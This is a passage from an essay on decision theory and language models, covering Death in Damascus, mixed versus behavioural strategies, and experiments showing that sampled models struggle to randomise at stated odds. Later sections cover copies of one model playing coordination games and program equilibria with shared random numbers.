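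| Runs a copy of the traveller with the same seed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fair coin that Death can't predict saves the traveller half the time, and no other policy does better against either of the first two methods. A pseudorandom coin doesn't help if Death knows the seed. The rock, paper and scissors robot described earlier is in the same position. For a language model, a secret seed doesn't raise the average payoff in Newcomb's problem, but here it raises the chance of survival from zero to one half.

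Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, put Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus in the same class. In both, they say, evidential decision theory picks the act with the highest utility and causal decision theory does not. But the two problems differ once the agent can randomise. In Newcomb's problem, a coin flip would cost a would-be one-boxer about half a million dollars under Aaronson's rule, while in Death in Damascus it would save half of the travellers.

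### Whether to pay for the coin

In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against causal decision theory. In his version, the traveller can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where he goes. Death can predict whether he will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's paper, notes that tossing the coin cuts the chance of death from about 1 to 1/2, yet seems to be the wrong choice under causal decision theory.

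The causal theory never favours paying for the coin, because it holds Death's location fixed while it compares the options. Suppose survival is worth 100 units and the fee is 1. A traveller who is completely undecided gives each city a 50% chance of containing Death, so staying and going are each worth 50, and the coin is worth 49. More generally, if he thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability c, his chance of surviving is c in Damascus and 1 − c in Aleppo. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so at least one city is always worth 50 or more, while the coin is worth 49.

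Evidential decision theory reaches the opposite verdict. Given that he stays, Death is almost certainly in Damascus, and given that he goes, Death is almost certainly in Aleppo, so both options are worth about 0. The coin is worth 49, so he should pay for it. Ahmed also defended evidential theory in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which, according to a review by Weirich (2015), criticises the arguments for the causal theory.

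The evidential answer is compelling because, over many repetitions, about half the travellers who bought the coin would survive, while nearly all those who trusted the causal calculation would die. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu, 2018) defends causal decision theory and observes that Ahmed's story, like many supposed counterexamples, relies on an adversary with fantastic predictive power. An adversary with a copy of a language model would have most of that power over it.

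The *Death in Damascus* introduction gives a second objection to the simplest causal theory. The traveller may also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He buys it because he still thinks he has a good chance of surviving in the city he is about to choose. Once he has chosen, he realises that Death is there too and the ticket is worthless. The seller can then buy it back for one cent, making a profit of 99 cents.

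One repair is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows he has made it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable because taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better to someone who knows the prediction was probably "both". In Death in Damascus, neither Aleppo nor Damascus is ratifiable, but an even chance of each can be. A traveller who leans towards Aleppo thinks Death is more likely to be there, so he starts to lean towards Damascus, and he settles only when the two cities look equally safe.

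In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) supports this kind of approach with the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He argues that standard evidential decision theory violates this principle and standard causal decision theory does not. In the published version, he still finds both theories unsatisfactory and proposes a new one from which standard game theory follows under certain conditions.

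Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, examines attempts by Arntzenius and David Wallace to rescue a form of causal decision theory by describing deliberation that ends in a "mixed" decision. He argues that they miscalculate expected utility in many of the relevant cases, and tentatively prefers an alternative from James Joyce. Joyce rejects the principle about regret, holding that an agent may rationally choose something she knows she will regret, as long as the choice has the highest causal expected utility given all her evidence.

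A stable mixture differs from Ahmed's coin, because ratifiability depends only on how the options look to the agent, while survival depends on what Death can predict. If Death can foresee how the traveller's wavering will end, an even mixture protects him no better than a firm plan. If Death can't foresee it, the wavering already does what the coin would do, and the traveller needn't pay for one.

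Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer raise a related problem in which a seller offers two boxes and puts money in those she predicts the buyer will not choose. Oesterheld says that causal decision theory, as people usually describe it, would never require randomising here, because it would either favour one box or rate all ways of randomising between the two as equally good. Ratificationist versions do require choosing each box with equal probability. But if the seller adapts Nozick's rule and leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, no policy is ratifiable.

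Oesterheld adds that a ratifiable policy always exists if the payoff depends only on the action taken and on a finite number of samples from the agent's distribution. In that case a small change in p produces only a small change in the expected payoff, without the sudden jumps that Nozick's rule creates. A predictor that can only run copies of a sampled model, each with a fresh seed, is limited to such samples.

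*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's coin to argue for functional decision theory instead. Under that theory, Death's location varies with the traveller's choice, because Death's prediction depends on the same function that produces the choice. If the function outputs "Aleppo", Death is in Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus, so only the coin offers a real chance of escape. The paper acknowledges that comparing outputs requires working out what would follow if a fixed function returned something it does not in fact return, and that nobody has yet given a full account of how to reason from such an impossible assumption.

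## Whether token sampling is a mixed strategy

Ahmed's traveller pays for a coin toss because it protects him from Death. A sampled language model also varies its choices, but the variation may serve no purpose. If a model takes one box in 70 of 100 runs, we can't tell from that frequency alone whether it is randomising in the game theorist's sense.

### Four sources of one frequency

At least four processes could produce those 70 choices. The model could have a mixed strategy, in which the player randomly draws one complete plan before play and follows it, or a behavioural strategy, in which the player makes a separate random draw at each decision point. Under either strategy, there is a reason for the probabilities used.

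The model's strategy could also be to take one box every time, with occasional slips. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) introduced such slips, known as the trembling hand, into game theory. They are used to check which strategies still make sense if every player occasionally picks an unintended action.

Finally, the model could always make the same choice for a given prompt, while the prompts vary. If it takes one box exactly when the prompt lists that option first, and 70 of the 100 prompts list it first, it again takes one box 70 times.

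| Source of the frequency | Do the odds follow the incentives that should set them? | Do repeats of one exact prompt vary independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed strategy | Yes | Yes, if the player draws a new plan each time |
| Behavioural strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Trembling hand | No | Yes |
| Pure choice that depends on the prompt | No | No, they are all the same |

The incentive test requires care because the frequency of slips can also depend on payoffs. Roger Myerson later proposed that players are less likely to make mistakes that would reduce their payoff more, so raising a player's own prize would also change how often it slips. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, by contrast, a player's mixing probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs.

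In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's rule is the incentive that should set a player's odds of taking one box. A model that randomised strategically would always take one box if the prompt described Aaronson's rule, and would do so half the time if the prompt described the threshold of 1/2.

### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets a past move or anything learned during the game. For such a player, every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that produces the same probability distribution over outcomes, and vice versa.

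Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem twice in one conversation. Its mixed strategy is to take one box in both rounds with probability 0.6 and two boxes in both rounds with probability 0.4. A behavioural strategy gives the same results if the agent takes one box with probability 0.6 in the first round and repeats its choice in the second, which requires remembering that choice. To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, the agent makes a random draw in advance for every situation that could arise and records the results as a complete plan.

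Sampling a reply token by token is a behavioural strategy with perfect recall, because the odds for each token depend on every token drawn so far. If the operator instead used a file of noise drawn beforehand, the weights and the file together would fix a complete plan, and choosing the file at random would be a mixed strategy. Perfect recall is Kuhn's condition for the two kinds of strategy to be equivalent, so nobody could tell from the replies which one the operator used.

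Recall can fail between turns, though. In Foster's experiments, the chat software for Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. After requesting a random number, a model then received the number without the reasoning behind the request. A model called in a new conversation has no recall of earlier ones.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows how the equivalence fails without memory. A driver leaving a bar at night has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

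With a mixed strategy, he draws once at the bar and then either exits whenever he can or never exits. Neither plan gets him home, because that would require continuing at one exit and leaving at the other, so he can't expect more than 1. With a behavioural strategy, he exits with probability x at each junction, using a fresh draw each time:

expected payoff = 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)²

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best choice is x = 1/3, which gives 4/3.

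Now suppose that a program drives the car and calls a language model at each exit, always in a new conversation with the same prompt. If the model answers "exit" with probability 1/3, the result depends on the seeds:

| Decoding | First exit | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh seed for each call | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| Same seed for both calls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
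| Greedy ("continue" is the top token) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Reusing the seed turns a behavioural strategy into a mixed one and halves the expected payoff, even though the weights and temperature stay the same. SGLang's deterministic mode would reuse the seed by default, because its default seed is the same for every request.

John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker is absent-minded in this way. His result covers a single player whose payoff depends only on what happens, so it doesn't apply when a predictor responds to the player's odds of choosing each action.

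Piccione and Rubinstein consider the example paradoxical because the driver seems to want to change his plan on the road. With x = 1/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so when he arrives at an exit, he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he then recalculates the best exit probability, he gets 2/3 instead of 1/3, though he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

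Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict. A calculation supports them if the driver decides only what to do at the present exit and takes the odds at the other one as given. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also find that the best plan is consistent if they treat the driver at each exit as a separate self.

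*Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, a lecture by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes imperfect recall as sending two proxies with the same strategy, neither of whom knows whether the other has arrived. Two calls to a model without memory fit this description closely. It is less clear that one call should treat the other's probabilities as fixed, since both run the same weights.

### A game in which a player's own prize shouldn't matter

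Foster's November 2026 experiments apply the incentive test to six models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The game is a version of matching pennies in which Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base amount, which is $10, $100 or $1,000, and k is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
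|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between its two actions. If Row plays Top with probability t, Column expects t + 2(1 − t) from Left and 2t + (1 − t) from Right, which are equal only at t = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability s, Row expects ks + (1 − s) from Top and s + 2(1 − s) from Bottom, which are equal at s = 1/k. Raising k should therefore not change Row's probabilities but make Column play Left less often, even though the extra money goes to Row.

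The models did the opposite as Row, playing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies with reasoning on and k = 8. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoff ratios, 96% of people in Row's position also chose Top. Gemini may have recognised the study, since 42% of its Row replies at k = 4 and a $100 base prize named Goeree or Holt.

The models' choices often did not vary between replies. Gemma 4 was given 72 versions of the Row prompt at k = 4 and k = 8, covering three base prizes and 12 ways of labelling and ordering the actions. In 65 of them, it chose Top in all 40 replies. At k = 2, Gemma 4's even split as Row came from always choosing the first-listed action, as described earlier. The other five models also chose that action in about 97% of replies or more. Nemotron's near-even split as Column, 47% Left at both k = 4 and k = 8, also came from favouring the first-listed action.

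Gemma 4 and Haiku looked more strategic as Column, and their replies did vary within a single prompt:

| Share choosing Left as Column | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 16.2% | 14.7% |

The equilibrium share halves between k = 4 and k = 8, but both models' shares fell by less than three points. Judged at k = 8 alone, both models would appear to mix in nearly the right proportions.

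Foster also read 68 randomly chosen replies, though he chose his categories after seeing the data and had only the provider's summaries of the commercial models' reasoning. All 48 replies in the sample from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku worked on the equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. When Gemma 4 and Haiku chose Right as Column, they usually cited its larger weight in the equilibrium. When they chose Left, they treated the two actions as equally good for themselves and picked the one with higher joint earnings. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. The random draws seem to have influenced which argument a reply reached, and that argument then determined the action.

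### When the prompt states the odds

A model might fail at this game because it picks the wrong odds or because it can't carry out the right ones. To test the second possibility, Foster removed the opponent and simply told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Here are the results for two models with reasoning on, with and without a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1:

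| Stated probability | Haiku | Haiku with tool | Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 33% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% | 50% | 70% | 49% |
| 67% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 66% |
| 90% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 89% |

The other four models did much the same without the tool. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9 percentage points to 18.

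*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had already found this pattern in eight models. When asked to answer "1" with 45% probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2 of 100 calls, and its answers switched abruptly once the requested probability passed one half. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference. In a more realistic task, five models had to assign a stretch of genetic code to gene A or gene B in proportion to earlier counts of 1,000 and 1,500. All five worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never answered A.

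Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature can't fix this when the gap between the top two logits is too large, and on some of their tasks it was more than 14. A 70:30 split between two tokens requires the gap divided by the temperature T to be 0.85, so a gap of 14 would require a T of about 17. At the maximum setting of 2, the second token would still have only a 1 in 1,100 chance.

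The model could state the odds accurately when asked to describe them. This is easy when the prompt has already supplied them, but Jang and colleagues found a similar advantage for describing over simulating with real survey data. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the true distribution. GPT-4o's error was 0.22 when it predicted the distribution of Americans' answers directly and 0.46 when it answered as one simulated respondent at a time.

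### Base models randomise better

Developers first train a base model to predict text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared models before and after this second stage on five sets of stated odds, using the same measure of error:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

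In OLMo-2, a model with a fully public training pipeline, the error rose at every stage of the later training, from 0.24 to 0.44. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text and code did slightly better than the original, so more training alone doesn't explain the rise. Contrary to the averages, the tuned Llama model came within two percentage points of a 70:30 split, while its base version missed by 15. No base model was reliable on all five tasks.

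West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had language models play rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that could read the model's probabilities for its next move and always played whatever beat the most likely one. This opponent resembles a predictor that knows the model's odds but not its random seed. Against it, a player choosing uniformly at random would break even on average. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For Meta's tuned version, the gap was 50 points.

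Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with a single right answer is the cause. It may contribute, but the Mistral model also got much worse, and Jang and colleagues describe it as having no reinforcement-learning stage. Learning to imitate good answers may be enough to make a model favour one response.

### Draws that are too even

A model can choose options in the right proportions and still be easy to predict. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with its earlier ones visible. When the stated odds were even, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time. But they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so someone who always forecast a switch would have been right that often.

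All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads about 25% of the time, so independent choices would have produced about 12 such sequences. When the stated odds were one third, it chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. These models were matching their totals to the stated odds instead of choosing each letter independently.

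*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts sample generation as a strength of large models, and reports that their samples sometimes match a target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's would. This helps when the samples are meant to summarise the distribution, but it is a flaw when they are meant to hide the next choice from an opponent. Independent draws often miss the target, so an unusually close match suggests that each choice depends on earlier ones, which could help the opponent predict it.

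### A random-number tool

With access to the random-number tool, all six models followed the stated odds almost perfectly. They requested a number for nearly every decision and typically chose the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what would be expected from an exact randomiser with samples of that size.

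In matching pennies, nobody told the models to use the tool or which odds to aim for. At k = 8, with reasoning on, the results were:

| | Top as Row | Top as Row, with tool | Left as Column | Left as Column, with tool | Decisions that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 85% |
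| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 2% |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where the two actions are symmetrical, but almost never used it when Row's prize was larger. Nemotron nearly always used it and still played Left far too often as Column, so it could randomise but did so with the wrong probabilities. An opponent that had studied half of a model's replies could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Against Haiku and Luna, any gain was too small to detect.

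With the tool, the model chooses the probabilities and a number drawn outside the model selects the action, which comes closest to a textbook mixed strategy. Foster cautions that offering the tool also adds a paragraph to the prompt and gives the model another turn, so the number may not account for the whole effect. The numbers were also pseudorandom, so a predictor with the seeds could have known each draw in advance.

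### The agent's strategy or the operator's noise

The formal argument for counting the sampler as part of the agent's strategy is that a behavioural strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions in every situation, and a sampled policy does too. In game theory, a player doesn't need to know why it has those probabilities, and a predictor's accuracy depends on them regardless of what produced them.

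The trained weights also partly determine how random the replies are. Reinforcement learning samples replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so training on a game that punishes predictable play could in principle teach a model useful odds. The weights can also make the operator's settings irrelevant. When Gemma 4 answered immediately in the stated-odds task, it never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 replies with unequal odds, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

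The case for calling the sampler noise is that its odds depend on the temperature the operator sets, whereas the odds in a mixed strategy should depend on the game. When Foster raised the temperature for immediate answers in matching pennies, the choices for each prompt moved towards an even split, whatever the equilibrium was. For Qwen3.8, the less common action in each prompt rose from 9% of replies at T = 0.25 to 31% at T = 1.25. Raising k from 4 to 8 should have halved the model's share of Left as Column, but that share fell only from 56% to 52%. To use the sampler strategically, an agent would need to allow for the temperature, which the prompts didn't mention.

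The written reasoning also gives little sign that the models treat sampling as something they can use. A keyword search of the stated-odds replies found phrases such as "cannot randomise" in 88% of Nemotron's, 68% of Qwen3.8's and 45% of Haiku's, although the tokens in those sentences were themselves randomly sampled. Many replies instead described an imaginary draw, such as a coin landing or a number coming up. About 65% of Gemma 4's did this, yet every one of its replies with unequal odds ended in the more likely letter. Keyword counts are crude, but the models' choices are consistent with them.

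Calculating payoffs or a predictor's accuracy requires treating the sampler as part of the strategy, because the weights alone don't determine how often the model makes each choice. But operator noise is a better explanation than a mixed strategy for why the choices vary in these experiments. This noise usually isn't a trembling hand, meaning a slip in which the model argues for one box and then takes both. If the model argues for taking both boxes and then does so, its choice follows from its reasoning, even if an early random draw started that reasoning.

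The distinction matters for Nozick's rule, which penalises only conscious randomising. Ordinary sampling probably doesn't count, since these models write as if they were choosing one action on its merits. A model that requested a random number and took both boxes whenever the number was below 0.1 would be consciously randomising, even if an ordinary sampled model took both boxes just as often.

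## What copies of one model share when their outputs differ

Operators often run many copies of one model at once, and two copies may have to interact. The two have the same weights but may choose differently because their tokens come from different random draws. What one copy can infer about the other depends on how much they share.

### The function behind a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory for agents that reason alike, and they begin with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither twin can affect what the other does. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because it treats both choices as outputs of a single function.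 The twins will therefore choose the same thing, and both get more if they cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. It connects the two distant calculators mentioned earlier because they compute the same sum. A coincidental similarity doesn't create this link. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. When functional reasoners imagine a function having a different output, they imagine that output everywhere the function is computed.

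The argument assumes one output for each input. A functional agent, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, doesn't imagine that her decision function could give one answer today and another tomorrow on the same input. A sampled model does exactly that if the input is the context and the output is a choice. So its copies must share some other function, and two of the four distinguished earlier are good candidates:

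- **Context to probabilities.** Copies with the same weights, context and settings share this function whatever tokens they draw. A functional reasoner would then be choosing p, here the probability of cooperating.
- **Context and seed to text.** Copies share this function too, but copies with different seeds evaluate it on different inputs.

The second candidate creates a problem for an agent that chooses only its own action. A copy with seed 17 would choose only the output for seed 17, so it could treat the choice of a copy with seed 42 as separate and defect. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of the theory avoids this problem because its agents choose a policy, which is a complete map from observations to actions. They set that version aside in their paper because it matters only in certain problems with several agents.

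This is such a problem. If the seed counts as an observation, each copy chooses an action for every seed. When the seeds are independent, the expected payoff depends only on the share of seeds that lead to cooperation, which is again p. When the copies share a seed, they also share the draw, so they make the same choice unless rounding differences lead them to different choices.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

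Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma with smaller payoffs. A copy that defects alone gets 5, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a copy that cooperates alone gets 0. Both cooperate with probability p, on independent draws. The expected payoff for each copy is:

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This rises until p = 1, where it is 3, so the best policy is to cooperate every time. If the payoff for defecting alone is 7 instead of 5, the same sum gives 1 + 5p − 3p², which is highest at p = 5/6. With a common seed the copies always make the same choice, so no copy defects alone and each copy's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

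| | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 5/6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, lone defector gets 5 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 3 |
| Independent draws, lone defector gets 7 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 3 |
| Common seed, lone defector gets 5 or 7 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3 |

Always cooperating stops being best once the lone defector's payoff exceeds 6. When p is slightly below 1, most rounds with any defection have only one defector. Such a round gives the pair a total of 7 + 0 = 7, compared with 3 + 3 = 6 for mutual cooperation. These rounds can occur only if the copies' random draws differ.

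A causal reasoner would hold the other copy's probability of cooperating, p, fixed and find that defecting always pays more, so two causal copies earn 1 each. An evidential reasoner's choice depends on what it knows about p, as in Neal's example of a population with two values of p. A copy that is unsure of p can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, but it would defect if it knew p exactly. Functional decision theory gives the same answer in both cases because it evaluates p itself rather than the result of one draw.

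### Two doors

In another game, two copies choose between the same two doors and win only if they pick different ones. Any fixed choice fails, because both copies make it. If each copy independently picks the left door with probability x, they win with probability 2x(1 − x), which peaks at one half when x is one half. With ten doors, copies that choose uniformly and independently win 90% of the time. With either number of doors, copies that share a seed pick the same door and lose, except in the rare case where a rounding difference changes one copy's choice.

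SGLang's deterministic mode, which gives every request the same seed by default, would therefore be a poor choice for this game. Separate seeds don't guarantee success either. If two copies of Gemma 4 favoured the first-listed door as strongly as the model favoured the first-listed action in Foster's symmetrical game, they would always choose the same door, whatever their seeds.

Labels solve the problem completely. If the prompts call one copy "A" and the other "B", a policy can send A left and B right. The labels make the contexts different, so even copies that decode greedily can succeed. Labels also help in the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 7. If the copies share a random number, A can defect when it is below one half and B can defect otherwise. Each then expects 3.5, which is more than either can get from independent draws or from a common seed without labels. The copy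 that has to cooperate gets nothing in that round, so the scheme works only if that copy follows the policy after seeing the number.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game much like the one with doors. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to her, but admit that they don't know a principled way to construct an equally unfair game for a rival theory. When they say she always loses, they assume that she and her copy act alike. If each instead chooses between two actions independently and with equal odds, Fiona escapes punishment half the time, as would any other agent playing against the copy.

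### Programs that run each other

The copies above have information that they are copies, but they cannot inspect each other. Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once by both submitting a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

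This arrangement breaks easily. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. Copies of one model would pass a test for identical weights, but a model and its slightly retrained successor would fail it.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written:

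1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do whatever it does.

If two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Without step 1 the chain would never end. With ε at 0.05, it stops after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that action, and so on up to the actual players. The players' draws affect only the length of each chain, so both players always cooperate even though their draws differ. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates 5% of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

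However, the program has access only to its opponent's probability of cooperating, p, and not to the opponent's actual draw. When ε is very small, the program also cooperates with a probability close to p, on an independent draw, so the opponent's expected payoff is almost the same as in the game between copies. If a lone defector gets 5, the opponent can't do better than to cooperate every time. If a lone defector gets 7, the opponent can earn about 3.08 by cooperating five times in six, so two of Oesterheld's programs no longer form an equilibrium.

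Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out how much shared random numbers can help in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They treat every program as deterministic, with a list of random numbers as part of its input. A sampled model with its noise saved in a file fits the same description. They also suggest interactions between language models as a possible application, with the prompts as programs and the models as interpreters.

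With three or more players, the original program has a problem even before anyone tries to cheat. If each simulation starts two more with probability 0.95, they multiply faster than they stop. By Cooper and colleagues' calculation, the whole process would then have at most about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Their solution is for a program to pass its own random numbers on to everything it simulates:

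1. The program reads down its list to the first number below ε.
2. If that is the first number on the list, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, including itself, on the same list with some of the first numbers removed.
4. It chooses its action from the simulated history, much as a player in a repeated game responds to earlier rounds.

All the simulations stop at the same number, so the process ends. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the players themselves share the list, programs of this kind can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. In the game where a lone defector gets 7, this includes an average of 3.5 each.

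Some of these outcomes can't be reached without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone ends up with 9.

Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two simulate him with their own numbers, so each detects a defection only 3/4 of the time. One may detect a defection when the other doesn't, and either may wrongly detect one when he cooperates. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, he averages about 10.66. Either average exceeds the 10 he gets by cooperating, so he has a reason to defect. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program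 that relies only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers. With a shared list of random numbers, the other two can detect the same defection and hire the lawyer together.

Three players can sometimes cooperate even when their draws are independent. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, punishment works without coordination, and Cooper and colleagues get a result almost as strong as the one with shared numbers.

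When programs share random numbers, they have to punish players who use private ones, since private numbers could hide a defection. Oesterheld tells Filan that this is awkward when a player has a good reason for secrecy, such as choosing a password. Filan worries that real players would have to agree on which public source of random numbers to use and how to read it. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback of the method, though programs with slightly different values of ε would still finish. Agreement is easier for copies of one model, because an operator can give them the same list of numbers.

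### Random bits that the predictor cannot see

One proposal, from an online discussion of decision theory, is to give an agent random bits that all its copies share but the predictor can't read. The proposal was meant for a harder version of the game against Fiona's copy. In this version, the predictor runs Fiona many times to measure her odds, does the same with a standard version of her, and punishes her if the odds are close. Drawing at random no longer helps Fiona, because her odds match the standard version's.

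Under the proposal, Fiona's designer gives her a random password before the predictor copies her, and she uses it to pick her odds. If she has 100 well-separated sets of odds to choose from, she picks the same set as the standard version, which lacks her password, about one time in a hundred.

A participant objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The reply was that the goal is a decision theory that does well in as wide a class of problems as possible, and that a class allowing secret bits still includes Newcomb's problem. In that problem, the predictor can run a copy that contains the password and see how many boxes it takes.

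A variation on Death in Damascus shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose two copies of the traveller survive only if they go to the same city and Death goes to the other. Death knows their policy and picks a city in advance.

| How the copies choose | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| A fixed city | 0 |
| Independent fair draws | 1/4 |
| A fair draw that they share and Death can't see | 1/2 |
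| A fair draw that they share and Death can see | 0 |

The shared bits help only because Death doesn't have them, so in this game the objection is right that they work by making the predictor worse. In Newcomb's problem, as shown earlier, hiding a draw leaves the average payoff unchanged, so secret bits don't help the agent or undermine the problem.

The proposal also needs a predictor that can run the copies but can't read their memory. This is hard to arrange for software, since anyone who has the whole program usually has the password too. It is more plausible if the predictor can only send prompts to a company's server. A secret watermark key would work like the password if it fixed every random draw, because all the company's copies would use it and outsiders could not reproduce the copies' choices.

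### Which description of the computation counts

Functional decision theory depends on there being a fact about which function an agent computes and where else that function is computed. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no such fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the minus sign has its usual meaning, but the same function in different notation if it marks positive numbers in that country. The calculators' physical workings don't determine which interpretation is correct. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent, and so whether the theory recommends taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem, depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

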